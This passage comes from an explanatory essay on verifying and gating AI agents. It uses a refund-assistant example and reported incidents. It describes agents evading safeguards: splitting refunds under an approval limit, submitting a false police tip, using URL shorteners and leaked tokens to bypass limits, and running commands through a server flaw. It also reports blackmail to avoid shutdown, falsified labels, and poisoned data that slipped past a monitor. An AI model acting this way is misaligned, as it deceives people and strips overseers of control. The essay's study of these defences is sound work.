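In the last row, as in the invented refund test, the agent completed fewer tasks with the system than without it, but completed more tasks safely. On the airline and shop tasks, total completion also rose, because the agent broke no rules with Soteria and all its completions were safe. Kamath and colleagues had found similar but smaller gains with Agent-C.

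Soteria's record of zero violations is less impressive than it looks, because He and colleagues scored the runs against the same rules that the monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. The gains in completion are stronger evidence, since the benchmark determines completion separately. The monitor seems to matter more than the proofs about plans. On the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, adding plan verification and a library of ready-made parts to a basic plan raised safe success from 32% to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. The researchers always added the monitor last, so the comparison doesn't show what it would achieve without a plan. Writing a new plan at every turn raised Opus's average cost per airline task from $0.32 to $0.80.

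### How strong the evidence is

In August 2026 Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine of the field's main claims. They used GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim starts at High and drops one level for each of these problems in its evidence: weak study methods, conflicting results, test conditions unlike real use, and too little data. A grade of Very Low means larger studies would probably find a substantially different figure.

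Two of the nine claims were graded Moderate, seven Very Low, and none High. Four of the nine are most directly relevant to the checks described here.

| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
| Over 90% of models' temporal-logic translations are syntactically correct | At least four studies | Moderate |
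| Enforcement during a run achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | Two studies | Very Low |
| Enforcement reduces safe success | One study | Very Low |

Even the two Moderate grades are generous. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at Low, so one downgrade would put both claims at Very Low.

The last claim in the table conflicts with the results of its own source, *The Verifier Tax*, which is a bigger problem than its grade. Safe success with the policy-aware verifier was equal to or higher than without it in all four comparisons. The claim of 100% conformance has a low grade, but full conformance follows from checking every call exactly, as with Agent-C, so more experiments would mainly reveal bugs. Further studies could still change the estimates of how many tasks agents complete under these checks and how often the rules themselves are wrong.

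Dantas and colleagues closed their main search in May 2026, and a repeat search in September found ten eligible studies that the first had missed. Their grades also leave out the work by Reddy, Kekatos, He and their colleagues. Those studies add a replicated result and newer models, but they rely heavily on the same few simulated airlines, shops and banks, so they would probably not raise the grades much.

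## Failures that a correct proof leaves open

The system can still fail even if the proof about the session code is correct, the gate has no bugs, and the log records every field the rules mention. Moon and Varshney list three sources of failure in a system built by their method. The proof may not go through, which Dafny reports. An effect may bypass the verified interface. The policy may also leave out something its writers wanted, as the shop's policy does.

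### A $150 refund in two halves

A customer paid $150 for a lamp that arrived broken. R2 requires a staff member to approve any refund over $100, but it is Friday evening and nobody will answer before Monday. The assistant refunds the order in two payments of $75.

| Rule | First $75 | Second $75 |
|---|---|---|
| R1: identity verified first | holds | holds |
| R2: approval for any refund over $100 | holds, because $75 is under the limit | holds for the same reason |
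| R3: at most $500 a day per customer | holds, total $75 | holds, total $150 |

The model need not be hostile to do this. Training that rewards finished tasks could favor a route that avoids a three-day wait.

The manager wanted a person to look whenever more than $100 goes out on one order, but R2 tests each payment separately. Let S(o) be the amount the shop has already refunded on order o before the current payment. A new rule, R5, requires approval for any refund that brings an order's total above $100:

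G ∀o ∀a ((refund(o, a) ∧ S(o) + a > 100) → O approved(o, S(o) + a)).

The first $75 still goes through. The second would bring the total to $150, so a staff member has to approve $150 on that order. The approval is for the total because someone who was asked to approve "$75 on order 4417" would think it was a small matter. Using the total also fixes a fault in R2, which would let one $120 approval cover two $120 payments on the same order. Under R5, the second payment requires an approval for $240.

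A gate can enforce R5 by keeping a total for each order. But R5 compares that total with whatever number a person approved, and Ray's method for analyzing rules in advance is guaranteed to work only when the rules compare totals with fixed numbers.

R5 stops the split refund but leaves other ways to avoid approval:

| Way around R5 | Tighter rule | Who else would have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $75 on each of the customer's two orders, though only one lamp broke | Add up refunds by customer | Anyone with two genuine small problems |
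| Pay $75 to each of two accounts in one household | Add up refunds by street address | Neighbors in an apartment building |
| Pay $75 in money and $75 through a new store-credit tool | Count credit as a refund | Customers who only want credit |
| Pay $100 and close the case, though the shop owes $150 | Require approval for every partial refund | Someone due $15 for a scratched lampshade |

The last of these is troubling because the assistant avoids the wait by underpaying the customer. R5 could make underpayment more common by blocking the easier route.

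R5 also delays some legitimate refunds. Suppose a customer orders two $75 lamps and reports one broken in the morning and the other in the afternoon. The log would contain two $75 refunds on one order, as in the split refund, so any rule over those events has to treat the two runs alike. The shop could also log which lamp each refund is for, but the model would fill in that field, so the rule would depend on the model filling it in correctly.

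### A rule that nobody wrote

The shop's manager could have thought of R5 in advance, but a real incident from July 2026 is a harder test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect tips about real homicides. The model filled in and sent the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator.

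Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* says the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and destructive actions. They did not prohibit submitting forms. The model left the name and contact fields blank, so a gate enforcing all five prohibitions would have allowed the false tip to police, unless its definition of "destructive" covered false statements.

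Several rules over observable actions would have stopped it, at different costs:

| Rule | Would it have stopped the tip? | Cost to ordinary web use |
|---|---|---|
| Submit no forms | Yes | The agent can't search a library catalog or look up a train, since search boxes are forms too |
| Allow only GET requests, which browsers use to fetch pages | Yes, if the form used POST, the usual method for sending data | Sites that use POST for searches stop working |
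| Submit forms only to approved sites | Yes, unless the list included this site | The agent can't try tasks on randomly chosen pages |
| Have a person approve each submission | Yes, if the person read it | An unattended test halts at every form |
| Submit nothing to government addresses | Probably not, because the address ends in .com | Small |

The GET rule looks like the best trade-off for an unattended test. It would have spoiled some of the example tasks, but nobody needed the results of any particular one. An agent booking a trip for a customer has to submit forms, so the sensible rule there is to require the customer's approval.

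Somebody could well have written the general rule beforehand, since people had already thought of rules like it. Centrum.cz notes that OpenAI advises developers to let sandboxed agents contact only approved addresses, and that Google expects the user to confirm before a browsing agent sends a message or a form. Anthropic conceded that its own instructions were imprecise.

A rule specifically about the police is less likely, although news coverage had hinted at the need for one. BGR's *Claude 4 AI will try to report you to authorities* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 might send bulk emails to the media and law enforcement. This happened in tests that gave the model a command line, instructions to take initiative, and evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users. Later that year CBS News ran *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*. A developer who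 had read both might have forbidden emails to law enforcement, but using the web form would not have broken that rule.

O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models*, a 2025 opinion piece, argues that nobody can write reasonable rules for every situation, or making laws would be much easier. This is a persuasive objection to lists of prohibitions, but a developer can instead list the permitted actions and block everything else, including kinds of action nobody foresaw. That policy would have stopped the tip but not the split refund, which consists entirely of permitted actions.

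Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that disclosed the tip, sorts its cases into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a token or fee to reach data, and using URL shorteners to evade limits in a fetch tool. The shorteners are the closest real parallel to the split refund. Some of Anthropic's fetch tools limit the length of the addresses they accept, partly to block injection attacks. Several models used free services to shorten long addresses. The short address met the limit, just as each $75 refund satisfied R2, but the request still reached the long address. A stricter tool could follow each redirect and measure the final address, though an agent might then find another site to relay its request.

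Rules are harder to write for the cases involving data. Search Engine Journal describes how Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to browsers. The model used them to query the map's server directly and obtained data that normally costs money. A ban on using tokens found in web pages would probably also stop the map from loading, because the page presumably sends the same tokens itself.

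Anthropic has since added measures to detect and block such behavior, and in its tests they stopped every reported case. This is weak evidence about future incidents, because those cases prompted the measures.

### Truth and purpose

The murder tip was harmful because it was false. An honest witness could have sent the police the same kind of request, with the same fields filled in. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that Pennsylvania's law against false reports applies to a person who knows that they have no information about the offense. A gate that checks tool names and fields can't determine what the sender knows.

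The refund assistant could do something similar in an email. Suppose the shop owes a customer $150, but the assistant pays $60 and falsely claims that the manufacturer covers only 40% of the price. R1 to R5 all hold. R4 holds because the email contains nobody else's personal data.

The shop can restrict what the assistant writes. If every refund email comes from a template, with the price and the amount copied from the order record, the email is accurate whenever the record is. But then the assistant can't answer unexpected questions in its own words, and that ability is one of the main reasons for using a language model.

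For free text, Moon and Varshney point to statistical methods. BEAVER, for example, computes guaranteed bounds on how often a model's output breaks constraints such as "no leaked personal information". These bounds hold for stated distributions of inputs and still require a definition of a violation that software can check. Moon and Varshney would like a theorem that combines such a bound on text with their own guarantee about actions, but leave this to future work. Developers also test for deception directly. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the tests for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether a model conceals or misrepresents obstacles that keep it from finishing a task.

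A gate can fail to detect a bad purpose, just as it can fail to detect a lie. In simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change, and mislabeling a transcript. Their apparent aims included protecting another model and influencing an evaluation. An agent that labels transcripts must be allowed to write "safe". If it writes "safe" on a dangerous transcript to protect the model that produced it, the log contains the same kind of event as an honest label. Having other reviewers relabel a random sample could reveal the pattern, but the gate would still have no basis for blocking any one label.

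### Harm from doing nothing

Suppose thirty customers write in one week that the same lamp gives off sparks. The assistant verifies each customer, refunds each one correctly and sends a polite email. It never tells the staff that the lamp may start fires. The shop's rules don't cover what the assistant should report, so it has broken none of them.

Adding "eventually warn the staff" wouldn't help, because a gate can't make the model act. The orchestration code could send the warning itself, for example after a classifier has marked three complaints about one product as dangerous. A proof could cover the counting and sending, but not the classifier's judgment that "it crackles a bit" describes a fire hazard.

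### Effects and facts beyond the log

Some effects don't appear in the log in a form that a rule can use, so the assumption of effect exclusivity fails. Suppose the shop's accounting program reads incoming email and pays any invoice from a company address. The assistant sends it a message that resembles an invoice, and the program pays. The gate records only an email, so no rule about issue_refund applies.

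According to Search Engine Journal, Claude Mythos Preview ran into an error while using a university's public analysis tool in one of Anthropic's tests. It found a script on the server that would return any file, had the script return its own source code, and discovered a flaw that let it run commands on the server. It then finished its calculations there. From Anthropic's side, these steps may all have looked like web requests, so a proof that the agent "only makes web requests" could have been correct throughout.

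Developers can also be wrong about where the system's boundary is. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were told they had no internet access, although they did. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds on general release. A proof about the test's permitted tools would not have protected against this error if it had also assumed that the network was closed.

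Even a complete log may contain false entries. For example, a thief holding the customer's phone will pass the identity check and get the money, even though R1 holds.

Some false claims are easy to check. Anthropic once had an agent called Claudius run vending machines in its offices, and CBS News reported that an employee got $200 out of it by claiming that it had already promised a discount. A rule that the agent may honor a discount only if its own sent messages contain the offer would have prevented this. The refund assistant has no comparable record of whether a lamp arrived broken. The shop could require the customer to return the lamp, but that would add postage and a longer wait.

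After Claudius lost money, the team added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to act as its chief executive and negotiate prices with it. If the shop connected an agent like this to ask_human, R2 would appear to hold on every run. The log would contain a valid approval before each large refund, but no person would have looked at any of the refunds.

### Agents that each obey their own rules

Suppose the customer with the $150 lamp complains to both the shop and the bank that issued the credit card. The shop's assistant gets approval and refunds $150. The bank's agent, following the bank's rules for disputed payments, reverses the original $150 charge. The customer now has $300 back for a $150 lamp.

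The customer paid 150, and each agent obeyed the rule "return no more than the customer paid". If the shop returns x and the bank returns y, then x ≤ 150 and y ≤ 150, but this guarantees only that x + y ≤ 300. The customer complained twice because nobody replied the first time, and may not have intended any fraud.

Within one company, the remedy is a shared counter. If the shop runs separate agents for refunds and deliveries, both should add to the same total S(o). Otherwise, R5 will allow $100 from each without approval. Between companies, neither gate has the other's log, so the shop and the bank would have to agree on how to report payments to each other before making them.

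Agents can also block each other. Suppose the refund assistant may not pay a refund until the warehouse's agent confirms the return, and the warehouse's agent may not issue a return label until the refund assistant has paid it. Both rules are safety properties and both agents obey them, so the customer gets neither a label nor a refund. A model checker can find this deadlock if it has both workflows, but the combined model can be very large. Ten agents with 24 states each have up to 24^10, or about 6 × 10^13, joint states.

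Among other things, OpenAI tests whether an agent carries out unauthorized requests from other agents. Such requests can spread an injected instruction through a team of agents. But in the double refund, neither agent asked the other for anything.

### The dispute over models of the world

Many of these failures arise because the mathematical model stops at the edge of the software. One response is to extend it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems with three parts:

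- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

With a good enough world model, the shop could prove claims about fraud or fires instead of only about payment calls. The guarantee may also be probabilistic, for instance that the chance of serious harm stays below one in a million.

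Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anybody can build the models a proof would need to cover the threats people worry about most. A proof concerns symbols, which only ever match physical things approximately. Dangers such as an engineered disease involve bodies and societies that nobody can model in the necessary detail, and predictions would need measurements of the starting conditions that nobody can collect. Dickson concludes that we can expect, at most, guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

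The best reply is that engineers have always relied on approximations. A bridge designer assumes a load heavier than any likely traffic instead of simulating every truck. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly allow a world model to include its own uncertainty, so that a proof can hold across a range of possibilities. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes reducing the need to model complicated systems by building new ones designed to be provable, such as hardware that runs only programs with the required proofs.

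The comparison with bridges has a weakness. Unlike traffic, a capable agent may search many routes to its goal and settle on one where the formal model is wrong. The URL shorteners and the university server are small examples. A safety margin for ordinary errors may not be enough for errors that the agent finds by searching.

How much of this applies to control flow depends on how much a rule covers beyond the code. In Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, the refund assistant's transition system is a very small world model that covers events only until the software makes a payment or sends an email.

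| Dickson's objection | Force against a proof of R1 |
|---|---|
| Proofs concern symbols, not physical things | Weak, since a program already consists of symbols, although computers can malfunction |
| The world is too complicated to model | None for "no payment before a pass", but full force for "no payment to a fraudster" |
| Nobody can measure the starting conditions | Weak for the program's variables, which the code sets itself, but stronger for old order records |
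| AI progress won't remove these obstacles in time | Weak, since AI already writes long proofs about code |

The last objection may still be right about the physical world. Claude's proofs for 123 software libraries show that AI can write the proofs, but not that it can build an accurate model of an epidemic.

Later work on agents mostly makes the narrower claim. Moon and Varshney cite Dalrymple and colleagues on how much labor proofs take, then verify an agent framework without modeling anything outside it. Ray describes runtime guardrails as instances of the guaranteed-safe program but disclaims "universal semantic safety". Dantas and colleagues found no approach that was at once sound, complete, scalable, grounded in meaning and able to preserve the agent's usefulness. Of these properties, grounding in meaning is close to what Dickson thinks is missing.

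Moon and Varshney's guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, but they acknowledge that gaps in the specification can defeat it. A more capable agent will probably find those gaps faster. Developers can repair each gap after discovering it, but someone may already have been harmed by then.

### What undecidability rules out

A broader objection is that mathematics makes verification impossible. It usually relies on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. A property of what programs compute is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that no single procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property.

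The argument is easy to follow for R1. Suppose somebody had a checker that always correctly determined whether a program could pay an unverified refund. Take any program M that pays no refunds, and build a new program that does two things in order:

1. Run M until it stops.
2. Pay $50 to a customer who has not passed the identity check.

The new program breaks R1 exactly when M stops, so a perfect checker could determine whether any such M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, and leaving out programs that pay refunds doesn't make the problem easier. Therefore, the perfect checker can't exist.

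This rules out a tool that takes any program as input and always returns the right answer. It doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the shop's session code, or a checker that sometimes rejects good programs. For example, a checker could require every payment to come directly after a test of the customer's identity. It would reject the program above for every M, even when M never stops and so never leads to a payment. Developers can tolerate this because they can rewrite a program that the checker rejects.

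The theorem also doesn't affect the search of a finite workflow, which has a finite number of pairs to visit, or a gate, which checks each action as it comes without predicting what the program will do later. It does rule out a test that catches every dangerous run_shell script and passes every harmless one, but the shop could still accept only the scripts that a cautious checker can prove harmless.

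The practical obstacle to verifying the language model itself is usually the number of possible inputs. A deterministic model that reads a limited amount of text and chooses one next token is a finite function, so in principle somebody could test whether it ever favors a particular token by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 inputs to try. Rice's theorem becomes relevant when the model runs in an unlimited loop with unlimited memory, because the whole system can then carry out any computation.

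*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo et al., 2024) applies Rice's theorem to alignment and concludes that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but that developers could still build systems from parts already proved to be aligned. That would avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem, but somebody would first have to define "aligned" precisely enough to prove that even one part is aligned.

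## Dividing the work between verification and training

The shop can prove that R1 holds but not that its assistant is well disposed, so it makes sense to use verification and training for the failures each can handle. How well the combination works depends on whether training addresses the harms that the rules miss, and on whether a gate changes how the model and its operators behave.

### What each method contributes

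Moon and Varshney rank alignment training below a proof under the havoc assumption, partly because standard safety training failed to remove the bad behavior of sleeper agents. These are models that behave well in training and badly in deployment.

But this ranking doesn't consider which harms a guarantee is about, and in many situations the shop needs both methods.

| Situation | What the gate does | What training has to do |
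|---|---|---|
| A caller fails the identity check and asks for a refund | Blocks the payment | Explain how to get a new code |
| The shop refunds less than the customer expected | Checks the amount and the recipient | Give the true reason |
| Thirty customers report that a lamp sparks | Nothing | Recognize the danger and tell the staff |
| Nobody can approve a $150 refund until Monday | Holds the payment | Tell the customer about the wait, and not split the refund |

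Verification and training also make each other more useful. A blocked proposal shows developers what the model would have done, without harming a customer, and they can use it as a training example. A sudden rise in blocks after a model update is a warning that something has changed. Better training reduces the number of blocked proposals, and so the number of tasks that might be left unfinished.

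### The arithmetic of 100,000 runs

Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 conversations. In 100 of them, the model tries to break a rule that the gate covers. In 50 others, it does some harm that no rule covers, such as sending a misleading email. If the gate stops a share g of the attempted breaches, and training removes a share t of both kinds of failure, the number of harms is

(1 − t) × [(1 − g) × 100 + 50].

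| | No gate (g = 0) | Perfect gate (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training (t = 0) | 150 | 50 |
| Training that halves both kinds (t = 0.5) | 75 | 25 |

The gate alone prevents 100 harms and training alone prevents 75, but together they prevent only 125, because 50 harms are counted in both figures. With a perfect gate, training reduces harm further only by preventing failures that the rules don't cover. Training that halved only the covered breaches would cut the total from 150 to 100 without a gate, but would prevent no further harm with one.

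The gate does better with these numbers because it covers most of the invented failures. If there were instead 20 attempted breaches and 130 uncovered harms, the gate alone would leave 130 failures and training alone would still leave 75. The count also treats a misleading email and a stolen refund as equally bad, though the shop may consider one worse than the other.

### Why the two may not act independently

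The formula assumes that a blocked attempt ends there. But the model may keep trying to finish its task by a permitted route, as the refund assistant did when it split $150 into two payments. If a fraction r of blocked attempts turn into uncovered harms, the gate alone leaves 50 + 100r. At r = 0.25 that is 75, no better than training alone. Using both would leave 25 + 50r, or 37.5, and training could reduce this further by teaching the model not to work around a refusal.

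There is little evidence about the size of r. The small models that Sah and colleagues tested often failed to recover from a rejection, which is giving up rather than finding a way around it. OpenAI tests whether its GPT-6.2 models bypass explicit denials. It has also found that models that often reason about being tested respect warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. This is mildly reassuring, but it also means that test results can't simply be taken as rates for real use.

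The people running the assistant may change their behavior too. After six months without a wrongful refund, the manager might let the assistant issue store credit, or stop having staff read its emails. In road safety, this response to protection is called risk compensation. If the wider powers multiplied the uncovered harms by k, the gate alone would leave 50 × k harms, which is more than there would be with no gate once k exceeds 3. The threshold is the same with training, since there would be 25 × k harms with the gate and 75 without it.

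It is not known whether operators of agents react this strongly. Giving an agent wider powers also has benefits, such as faster service, so some increase in harm might be acceptable. But the manager should base the decision on a separate count of the harms that verification doesn't cover, such as misleading emails, because a perfect record on R1 is no evidence about them.

### How far alignment training carries over

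The table is based on the assumption that training halves the uncovered harms as easily as the covered ones. This can happen only if training on some situations also improves behavior in situations the developers didn't anticipate.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied why some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of chats without tools. In unfamiliar situations, the models seem to have fallen back on what they had learned about AI from ordinary text, including science fiction.

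The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI declining very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| The same kind of examples, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
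| 3 million tokens of an AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice examples were the least like the test, since the AI took no actions and someone else faced the dilemma. They matched the result of the largest set of test-like examples with about one twenty-eighth of the data. Their quality mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

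The difference was clearer on a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehavior on held-out measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such dilemmas risky because it removes the visible misbehavior and leaves much of the underlying problem. The shop could make the same mistake if it trained the assistant on blocked proposals until the blocks stopped. It would lose its warning signal, perhaps without making the assistant any more honest.

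Other methods also carried over. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about AIs behaving well reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces its high-reward attempts. Adding descriptions of unused tools to chat-based safety training also helped a little. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a limited set of failures and that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

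A December 2026 account from the same company, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), is less encouraging. It reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalize and also found several that didn't.

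*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more grounds for optimism. AI agents in the study developed training methods for ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer conversations and on larger models, and beat methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public benchmarks. Nobody has thought to measure some of the harms that the shop's rules miss, so a 50% reduction is more plausible for misleading emails than for unknown kinds of failure.

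Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, which makes it harder to notice bad intentions by reading what it writes. This doesn't weaken the gate, because the gate doesn't use the written reasoning.

Training can also go wrong because of its data. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. With enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play. Screening out stories would also remove useful data, since stories were among the things that had improved Claude. The test deliberately favored Claude by letting it practice against the monitor, and screening is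 only one of Anthropic's defenses. The result does not show that any such data has reached a deployed model.

Removing suspicious examples may not be enough even when nobody is trying to hide them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why a version of Google's Gemini, trained on answers written by another model, blackmailed people in a similar fictional test. For some small sets of prompts, replacing those answers with a different model's removed the blackmail, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not.

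### Training on a checker's verdicts

For rules about order and data, developers can get training feedback from a formal checker instead of people. The model attempts a task several times, and the checker tests each trace against the rules. Training then reinforces the higher-scoring runs. In an early form of this method, Yang and colleagues ran a model checker on plans that a language model had written for driving tasks, then used the results as preferences for fine-tuning.

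A verdict of "pass" or "fail" on the whole run teaches little if every attempt fails. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, therefore give partial credit. Their language, also called AgentLTL, can state rules about which tools an agent calls, in what order, how often, and with which arguments. Variables can range over values in the trace, such as every file the agent has read. Each rule has a weight, and a run's compliance score is

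C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules).

Suppose the shop gave R1 a weight of 4, R2 a weight of 3, and a rule about the exact amount a weight of 1. A run that got only the amount wrong would score 1 − 1/8 = 0.875, and a run that broke only R1 would score 0.5. Partial credit is useful for learning, but a deployment standard should not give half credit to a run that pays a stranger.

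Elkoussy and Perez tested the system on 12 procedures at five levels of difficulty, requiring 2 to 50 tool calls. The tools do simple arithmetic and have uninformative names such as tool_a. One procedure sends the even numbers in a list to one tool and the odd numbers to another, then adds up the results. A program carries out each task correctly, and the software derives the rules from that reference run. Rules about the order and number of calls make up about 73% of the total weight, so that one early arithmetic error doesn't ruin the score.

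### What blocking did in AgentLTL

The same rules can check calls before they run, except for rules containing "eventually", which AgentLTL leaves until the end.

Elkoussy and Perez tried two forms of enforcement on seven models. *Block-and-warn* stops a forbidden call and warns the model, but lets the call through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. *Soft-block* has no such override and ends the run after repeated violations of the same rule.

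| Model | Compliance score, no blocking → block-and-warn | Correct answers, no blocking → block-and-warn | Correct answers, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 → 0.717 | 32.5% → 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 → 0.961 | 50.8% → 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 → 0.829 | 43.3% → 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 → 0.867 | 55.6% → 78.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 → 0.896 | 98.9% → 84.2% | 91.1% |
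| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 → 0.823 | 94.4% → 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 → 0.891 | 82.8% → 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised the compliance score for five of the seven models. The share of correct answers fell for five of the seven, although Elkoussy and Perez write that block-and-warn also helps most models on accuracy. The average share rose by about two percentage points only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much.

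The lost accuracy may reflect needlessly strict rules more than any inherent drawback of enforcement. Without blocking, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 94.4% of the tasks correctly but passed only 15.3% of the checks on the overall order of calls. The rules required the order used in the reference run, but the model could evidently reach the right answer in other ways. When the software enforced that order, the model's accuracy fell to 71.1%. A different order harmed nobody, since the tools only do arithmetic.

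After a warning, the models repeated the blocked call unchanged in only about 4% of cases involving arguments and 1% of those involving order. These rates don't show how often a blocked refund assistant would look for a loophole, because a changed call could be either an honest correction or a workaround.

### What training did in AgentLTL

For the training experiment, Elkoussy and Perez used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and 300 short tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times. The training method, called GRPO, compares the attempts with one another and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward was

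R = 0.5 C + 0.25 A + 0.25 e^(−d),

where C is the compliance score and A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The distance d measures how far the run is from the reference run. A missing, extra or wrong tool call adds 1, and the right tool with the wrong arguments adds 0.5. A run with one wrong argument and one extra call has d = 1.5, so the last term's exponential is about 0.22.

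| Test | Tasks | Correct answers, before → after | Compliance score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedures left out of training | 39 | 7.7% → 46.2% | 0.628 → 0.803 |
| Familiar procedures with new tool names | 39 | 23.1% → 61.5% | 0.647 → 0.772 |
| The full benchmark | 360 | 13.4% → 57.2% | 0.562 → 0.775 |

The model's average number of tool calls per task on the full benchmark also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. Its performance improved even when the tools had new names, so it had not merely memorized the old ones. The procedures left out of training were partly familiar, because other training tasks contained similar branches and loops. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 46.7% on one procedure in the full benchmark that used kinds of steps and tools absent from training. Elkoussy and Perez regard this as their strongest evidence of a transferable skill, but it comes from a single procedure.

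After training, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3% on seven small tasks with one loop inside another. On the hardest version, which also had branches, the model never succeeded before or after training.

The experiment can't isolate the checker's contribution. Elkoussy and Perez report no model rewarded only for correct answers and closeness to the reference run, and such a model might have improved nearly as much. Three quarters of the reward measures resemblance to a single reference run, directly or through rules derived from it. That suits arithmetic procedures but not customer service, where a good conversation can follow many different paths. They also tested blocking and training on different models, so their results don't show what the two achieve together.

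### The letter of a rule and its purpose

A rule that works well in a gate can be a bad reward. AgentLTL has a predicate Before(x, y), which is true only if the agent calls both tools and calls x first. Suppose the shop writes R1 as

Before(verify_identity, issue_refund).

As a gate, this blocks a refund that comes before any identity check and allows a conversation with no refund, because the missing calls could still come later. As a reward, it gives no credit to a finished conversation about opening hours. The model could earn full credit by asking that customer for a code and then paying a refund that nobody requested. The shop should reward

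¬Called(issue_refund) ∨ Before(verify_identity, issue_refund),

which also accepts runs without a refund.

An agent can satisfy a correctly written rule without being helpful. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked models where particular functions were defined in 16 software projects. A rule required every file or function named in an answer to appear in a file that the agent had opened. When a stricter prompt told the models to refuse if they lacked evidence, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Only 3.4% of its answers both passed and were correct. Most of the additional passes were refusals, which name no files and so satisfy the rule automatically. Prompting caused these refusals, but a model trained on that rule alone could learn to refuse everything.

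R2 has a similar weakness. On most training tasks, an assistant that understands why large refunds need a second opinion behaves exactly like one that has learned to keep each payment under $100. A checker for R2 gives both full marks. If the reward also favors finishing quickly, the second assistant will score higher whenever approval is slow.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show that identical examples can teach different values. According to The Decoder's article *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the team trained two copies of a model on the same preferences about cheese. One copy had first read documents explaining the preferences as support for American products, and the other had read documents explaining them as a matter of affordability. The first copy then favored pro-American policies, while the second preferred affordable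 art and fashion.

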